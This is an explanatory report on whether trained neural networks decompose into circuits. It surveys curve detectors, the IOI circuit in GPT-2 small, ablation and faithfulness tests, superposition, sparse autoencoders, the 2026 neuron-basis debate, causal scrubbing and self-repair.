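# Do trained neural networks decompose into circuits?

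## What it means to say a network is made of circuits

Researchers in circuits interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by finding small groups of connected components, called circuits, and working out what each group does. Their work is part of a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. This is necessary because developers design the training process but don't write the algorithms a network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

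A neural network is a long calculation built from units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A computation graph represents the whole calculation, with a node for each operation and an arrow, or edge, wherever one operation's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph (a subset of these nodes and edges) that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

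### Three claims from 2020

The idea took its present form in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of image classifiers by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. *Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that the fundamental unit of a network is the feature, which the paper defines as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper also held that people can study and understand both features and circuits rigorously. It modeled its claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept.

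Their best evidence came from curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers generated an image from scratch to excite one of these neurons, the image contained curves. Photographs that strongly excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle, as did the synthetic drawings that excited it. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.

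The circuit itself is in the weights that connect these neurons. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early, cruder curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights in the grid are arranged along a curve, with small or negative weights around them, so the full detector fires when the early one finds a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector. In the next layers, the neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it works, and the copy behaved much like the original.

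That last test is the most demanding, since a mistaken account would probably have produced a detector that failed. But it covers only one family of neurons in one network, and Olah and colleagues admitted that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They also reported neurons that were harder to interpret, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (called a polysemantic neuron). Their evidence for universality, which they fairly called anecdotal, was that they had found curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four image networks.

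### Mary and John in GPT-2 small

Language models have a different architecture, the transformer, and most later work on circuits concerns them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave researchers the now standard way of seeing this vector, as a residual stream that every component reads from and adds to:

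new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a query and compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones. It then "attends" to the positions whose keys match well, copying information from them. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, is a bank of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

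Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this picture to trace one behaviour through GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and has to supply the natural next word, "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and give the one left over. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of more than 100,000 such sentences, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

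Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find out which heads produce that gap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a chosen component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any effect must come from information about the landmark. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, in which no name repeats, so nothing indicates an answer. They also restricted the replacement to a single route from one component to another, a method they called path patching, which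 separates heads that act on the output directly from those that act through other heads. They worked backwards from the output, though the circuit is easier to follow forwards.

At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Two previous token heads and four induction heads produce the same information in two steps. The previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". The induction heads, at the second "John", then attend to that copy and use it to locate the first "John".

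The model produces its answer at the final word, "to". There, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", read the signal and write it into the queries of the next heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The signal carries both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. When the researchers patched in the outputs of these four heads from sentences where the two people had swapped roles, the logit gap went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now led by almost as much as "Mary" had before.

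Three name mover heads copy the name. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended fully to an arbitrary name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup heads take over the copying only when the name movers are disabled.

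The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The paper puts it at 1.1% of the model, but that is the share of all pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the proposed circuit implies, then repeating Mary's name should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did no harm. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

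### How to test a circuit

Measuring how much of the behaviour the 26 heads account for requires running them without the others. The other heads can't simply be deleted, because the components after them still need some input. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with something else, which may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. In the last case, ablation is the same operation as activation patching. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, probably because later components depend on the average level of their input. They used averages over the three-name sentences, which preserve the grammar but not the identity of the repeated name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the objection that both zeros and averages push a network into states it would never reach by itself.

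When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit in this way, the logit gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. However, they left all the MLP layers running, and when they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task at all. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with all the model's MLP layers. It also depends on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into any such test, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions, and finds that earlier work had combined them in many different ways.

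The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between pasting corrupted activations into a clean run, which shows what is necessary for the behaviour, and pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, which shows what is sufficient to restore it. Suppose a component C works if either A or B does. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still works, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A plays no part. If C instead needs both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, and the researcher might make the same mistake.

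Wang and colleagues designed three tests with such pitfalls in mind. Let F(C) be the average logit gap when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) the average logit gap when the whole model M runs.

- Faithfulness asks that |F(M) − F(C)| be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness asks that the two stay close under damage: for every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If a model contained two identical circuits side by side, either one would be faithful. But remove all of the one you found, and the model carries on while your circuit is empty.
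- Minimality asks that every component earn its place. For each component v there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference to F.

Nobody can check completeness in full for a circuit of this size, because the number of possible sets K grows exponentially, so researchers sample.

### Five claims in one

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, formally define a circuit as any subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and some edges connecting them. Under this definition, every network contains a circuit, because the whole network is one of its own subgraphs. The whole network is also perfectly faithful to itself and perfectly complete. Minimality is the only criterion it can fail, and it would pass that too if every component made some difference to the behaviour. Requiring only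 that some smaller subgraph reproduce the behaviour adds little, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 subsets, and it would be surprising if none of them came close.

The circuit hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues call it, is the stronger claim that language models carry out their capabilities through *small* subnetworks. People who speak of "the circuit" for a task usually mean something stronger still. This view contains five claims.

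1. The network has parts that can serve as units of explanation. Heads and neurons are the obvious candidates, but engineers chose them, and training need not divide its work along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues argue that it does not. Even the two founding examples differ here, since the nodes in *Zoom In* are features and those in the IOI circuit are whole heads.
2. Few of those parts matter for any given behaviour.
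3. Those few reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated.
4. No other set of parts reproduces it equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, name this the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They contend that most work on circuits takes it for granted, and that it is false.
5. Other networks trained on similar material learn the same circuit.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. If a model had two equally good circuits for the IOI task, they would meet the claims that circuits are small and faithful, but not the claim that they are unique. Every network might have tidy circuits that no other network shares. Olah and colleagues said this would not be fatal to their programme, though it would limit researchers to a handful of important models. Perhaps the most awkward case is a faithful circuit that passes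 every numerical test but explains rather little because each of its heads does several unrelated jobs.

The 2022 result mainly concerns how small and faithful the circuit is. Its uniqueness was hardly in question then. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically claim to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

### Circuits and modules

A circuit need not be a module, meaning a separate part with its own boundary. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of such boundaries. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links inside its components are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless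 of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. One can therefore study a room by itself in the short run, and needs only its average temperature in the long run.

The definition of a circuit doesn't require it to be isolated from the rest of the network. A head belongs to the IOI circuit because of its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", however strongly it also interacts with heads outside the circuit. Such interactions are everywhere in a transformer, because each component reads a sum that includes the output of every earlier layer.

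Circuits can therefore overlap, unlike Simon's rooms. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the original model. They also traced a second task, in which the model reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and must say what colour the pencil is. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with the same mover heads copying an answer. The IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the wrong word, while the colour circuit instead uses three heads that collect information from the question and direct the movers towards the right word.

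Circuits in the same model don't always overlap like this. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that other researchers described for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. But the colour circuit in GPT-2 Medium does seem to reuse heads from the IOI circuit. The model named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as they do to names. Disabling those mover heads to stop the model from saying "Mary" would therefore probably also damage its answers to colour questions.

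## Whether networks have parts from which circuits can be built

Simon's building suggests testing for parts by looking for groups of neurons with strong connections within the group and weak connections to the rest of the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated each network as a graph, with the size of each weight as the strength of a link, and used an algorithm to cut the graph where the links were weakest. The groups were more clearly separated in trained networks than in untrained ones, and often more clearly than in random networks with the same distribution of weights.

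However, a tightly connected group does not necessarily perform a distinct function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber instead looked for parts by function. They froze a trained network, picked one function it performed, and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for it. When a task required the same operation in two places, the networks tended to learn it twice rather than reuse the same weights. But the heads that Merullo and colleagues found at work in two different tasks show that language models reuse parts at least sometimes.

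Attention heads are probably too coarse to be the basic parts, because components of that size play many unrelated roles across different texts (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The obvious smaller candidate is the single neuron.

### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, like the one in *Zoom In* that responded to both cats and cars. This matters for circuits because a weight between two such neurons has no single meaning. The forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* gives an example in which two neurons each encode five features, so the one weight between them governs 25 connections between features.

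The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. It builds on the view of 1980s connectionists such as Paul Smolensky that a network can represent a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Superposition adds the claim that there are more patterns than units.

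Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and summing the results.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
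|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the network can discard the negative readings and recover A perfectly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse (few are active at once). It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron changes with all three features.

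Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. A two-neuron layer could store only two features, as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere with each other. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction, which became important in 2026, when researchers began to dispute whether superposition had ever been the right explanation.

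### Building circuits from learned features

If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to recover the hidden directions and use those as parts. Anthropic (2023) took this route in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after concluding that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

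f = ReLU(W₁x + b), x̂ = W₂f

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the error |x − x̂|² while penalizing the total activity in f, so that only a few features are active on any one input. In the example above, a successful SAE would have three features for the two neurons.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but a circuit also includes the steps between points. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with these features produces what they call a replacement model.

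From the replacement model they built attribution graphs. A graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the errors that the transcoder made. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took in the original model, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

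Each feature's input is then the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. It typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the sum, and the model combines them to get 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, because reversing the features for the 9 instead gave 91, while the same logic predicts 92.

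In Anthropic's own tests, a replacement model with ten million features chose the same next token as the original 18-layer transformer on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

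Fixing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the IOI circuit, the why is most of the explanation, because the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of this kind would miss that step.

### Errors and splitting

The 50% figure reflects an older complaint about SAEs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though the conversion to compute is hard to do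 well. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

Ameisen and colleagues handle the problem by adding the missing part back as error nodes, which makes the graph's model match the original exactly on the prompt being studied. But an error node has no incoming edges, so whatever passes through it is unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that two models can give identical outputs by different mechanisms, and they therefore test the graphs by intervening on the original model.

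Another objection is feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains several narrow features where a person would expect one. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers merged the three by hand into a "supernode". They tried to automate such groupings but found no method that worked every time. The paper's diagrams therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together, as well as on the size of the dictionary.

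There is also some doubt about whether features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A single vector could steer for four different tasks depending on its length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction always represented one concept and its length represented the strength of that concept.

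One could object that Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave strangely, so they are weak evidence about the directions a model normally uses. Hewitt anticipates this and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes these vectors. The experiments are compatible with many features being linear, as Hewitt accepts, but they make it risky to assume that a direction has the same meaning at every strength.

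### Splitting the weights, or training them to be sparse

SAEs and transcoders approximate what a network computes on its inputs, while parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Researchers began developing the method at Apollo Research and continued at Goodfire. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) summarize its aims in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*: the components should add up to the original weights, only a few should be active on any one input, and each should be simple. A later version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses components that each read one direction and write one direction, and estimates which of them matter by ablating them at random. Requiring the components to sum to the real weights reduces the concern that researchers are studying a stand-in for the network. Researchers have extended the method to small transformers, including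 GPT-2, which is much smaller than current models.

Another option is to train a network that is easy to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. They then pruned each model to the fewest nodes that could still do a given task. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses little more than two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.

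Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

This is good evidence that a transformer *can* consist of small circuits. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, and if anything it counts against the idea that they contain equally small circuits of neurons. Dense models are far more capable for the same compute, perhaps partly because their computations can share weights. Even with sparse training, the pruned circuits can be small and interpretable but unfaithful to what the model does, as Drori found in a replication cited by Turner and colleagues.

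### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". Earlier comparisons had measured an MLP's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons. They measured the neurons before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for scoring each neuron's effect, a circuit of 100 to 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb.

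With about 200 neurons, the circuit reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when the other neurons were held at their average values, and ablating only those 200 almost abolished it. Circuits made from SAE features were no smaller, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs, at least on this task. However, only MLP neurons were candidates for the circuit, so the attention heads kept running throughout, much as the MLPs did in the test of the IOI circuit.

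A small circuit could still consist of unreadable neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are readable. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

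The essay also revisits the original evidence for superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently to be stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, but architectural improvements made 99–100% of its neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data.

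Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture of text. On this account, a network short of neurons learns coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that single neurons would respond to unrelated things.

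In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

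The simulation test is more informative, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is fairly easy. In the simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They still concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" both times, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts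 were spread across many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

This is compatible with *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), which reports that even neurons strongly tied to one concept are consistently polysemantic. It sorted neurons by what activates them and found that different concepts tend to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. A neuron can respond to many things and still make one intelligible contribution at a time. Whether it counts as readable depends partly on whether a researcher wants to explain what activates it or what it contributes.

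### What the critics dispute

The most direct challenge concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. A person trying to follow the computation has to deal with every neuron kept. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched a shared expert in Goodfire's model that runs on every token. With that expert included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

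testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results came from. A description that works on ordinary prose may fail on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, or on attempts to bypass its safeguards. These are some of the cases where an explanation would be most useful, and a neuron's rarer jobs could easily go unnoticed in a sample that lacks them.

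Cammarata's essay also drew criticism from established researchers, which *MIT Technology Review* reported and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update.

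Potts's first criticism was fair in October, when the evidence was mostly informal, but it is less fair after the November experiments. Those experiments don't answer Hilton's objection, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

### From readable parts to readable connections

A circuit needs connections as well as parts, and the connections can be misleading even when every part is clear. A part in one layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and a part in a later layer reads from the stream along a direction. The dot product of that vector and direction is a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between the two parts. In the example with three features, a part that writes A and a part that reads B have a virtual weight of −0.5. A and B may be unrelated, in which case the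 connection exists only because the space has more features than dimensions.

Turner and colleagues looked for such interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with transcoder features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When that weight affects the output, it always makes the prediction worse, so someone reading the circuit from its largest weights would start with a connection that isn't useful.

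The researchers sorted useful connections from interference by measuring how much each weight affects the output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Earlier work at Anthropic had supported the second measure. In a toy model of interference weights where the intended circuit was known, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. In the transformer, removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3.

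Removing the interference still left a large circuit. Nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer network. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about eight million, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

The experiment used transcoder features, some of them polysemantic, so it did not test neurons directly. But the same crowding must affect neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 of them writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem by covering one prompt at a time, since most features are then inactive and their connections can be left out. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model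 would look sparser if described in other units, such as languages or parts of speech, but they have not found such units.

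## Whether a small circuit accounts for a behaviour, and whether it is the only one

When Wang and colleagues ran the IOI circuit without the model's other heads, it kept 87% of the logit gap. That result tests the choice of heads but not the description of what each one does. A researcher who picked the same 26 heads but misunderstood all of them would also get 87%. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test the description too.

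### Testing the whole explanation

If an explanation of a network is right, many changes to the network's activations should not affect its performance. Causal scrubbing makes all of those changes at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

Suppose a network takes three numbers as input and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D combines the results.

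1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. For each component in the explanation, pick another random input that gives the same result at that step. For A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3. Compute A's activation from that input instead.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds into A. The second and third numbers have no role in A under this explanation, so take them from any input at all.
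4. Give every component outside the explanation its activation on a random input.
5. Repeat this for many starting inputs, and compare the average performance with the original network's.

If A responds to the exact size of the first number, or to the third number, the swaps will scramble that information and performance will fall. The swapped-in activations stay in their usual range, unlike zeros or averages, and lose only their connection with the right answer.

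The researchers first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed that two of its heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they added an account of where the first two heads get their information, the explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance. It recovered 84% when they added an account of the third head instead, and 72% when they added both.

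They also tested the usual account of induction heads, the two-step mechanism that helps to locate the first "John" in the IOI circuit. In a two-layer language model, it recovered only 35%. A much less tidy account recovered 86%. It let the induction head compare three tokens in a row, let more information through from the first layer, and made a special case of three other heads.

It isn't obvious how bad a score of 35% or 72% is. In comments on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris said he had been wrong to think the meaning was clear: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Neel Nanda worried that the method is too strict. It allows a swap only when two inputs agree exactly, so it can't test whether a component tracks some quantity approximately. Another commenter reported that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well.

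A wrong explanation can also score too well. Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the correct name's logit, so an explanation that omits them makes the other heads look more effective than they are.

### Why Redwood gave up

The IOI circuit came from a Redwood project, and Shlegeris had encouraged the team to find the biggest circuit they could. Shlegeris described the circuit's causal scrubbing results as mediocre. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), he and Greenblatt recall applying the method to various published explanations and finding the numbers unimpressive. Within months, Redwood had stopped doing this kind of interpretability work.

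Ryan Greenblatt's own research supported the same conclusion. Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", a choice that accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's prediction error. Unlike most circuit research, this work didn't start with a behaviour that looked easy to explain. Greenblatt found a long list of small heuristics, including some that depended on capital letters, and no simpler way to reproduce their combined effect than to train another model. Greenblatt concluded that an experiment can show that Y is *part* of how a model does X, but researchers then report that Y is how the model does X.

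Redwood never published most of this work, and some of it used unusual architectures designed to be easier to decompose, so it is weak evidence about large models. But the point about selection applies to nearly every circuit in this report. Researchers chose the IOI task partly because a short algorithm solves it, so we can't infer from its small circuit how many other behaviours have one.

### Circuits that are too big, or too small

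Published circuits have also had mixed results on less demanding tests. Shi and colleagues tested several of them for the properties that an ideal circuit should have. The docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, passed their test of minimality. But they could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well these matched the model, so a fair part of each was unnecessary.

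Other circuits leave too much out. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that many published circuits fail strict tests that require them to be both sufficient and necessary. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs, a kind of failure that an average score of 87% can hide.

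The size of the circuit found for a task can depend partly on the method of ablation. Chen and colleagues showed this with ACDC, a program that starts with the whole network and deletes every edge whose removal barely changes the output. On the IOI task, with the same cut-off each time, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when the deleted edges carried activations from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. The larger circuits were also slightly less accurate.

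### When the network repairs itself

Ablation has a deeper problem if other parts of the network can compensate for what is missing, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do for the name movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed an important attention layer from a language model and found that a later one made up for part of the loss. They called such compensation the hydra effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose head A copies the right name, head B is its backup, and the rest of the model contributes a little.

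| Experiment | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A removed | 0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| B removed | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Head A supplies 86% of the gap in the intact model, but removing it lowers the gap by only 11%. Removing head B alone has no effect. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although the model can hardly do the task with both removed.

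Self-repair can happen without a backup head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the model's routine rescaling of the residual stream before it computes logits. Removing a head's large contribution shrinks the stream, so the rescaling makes everything else in it larger, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

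Ablation can also make a part look more specialized than it is. Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped only one video game from running. Those transistors carry out basic operations that are not specific to that game.

Wang and colleagues include the backup heads in their circuit, which is why it has 26 heads and not 18. Their completeness test more or less requires this, because a circuit without backups would fail under damage that the full model can withstand. Self-repair could instead be taken as evidence against circuits, since a network that still works without its supposed circuit must have another way to do the task.

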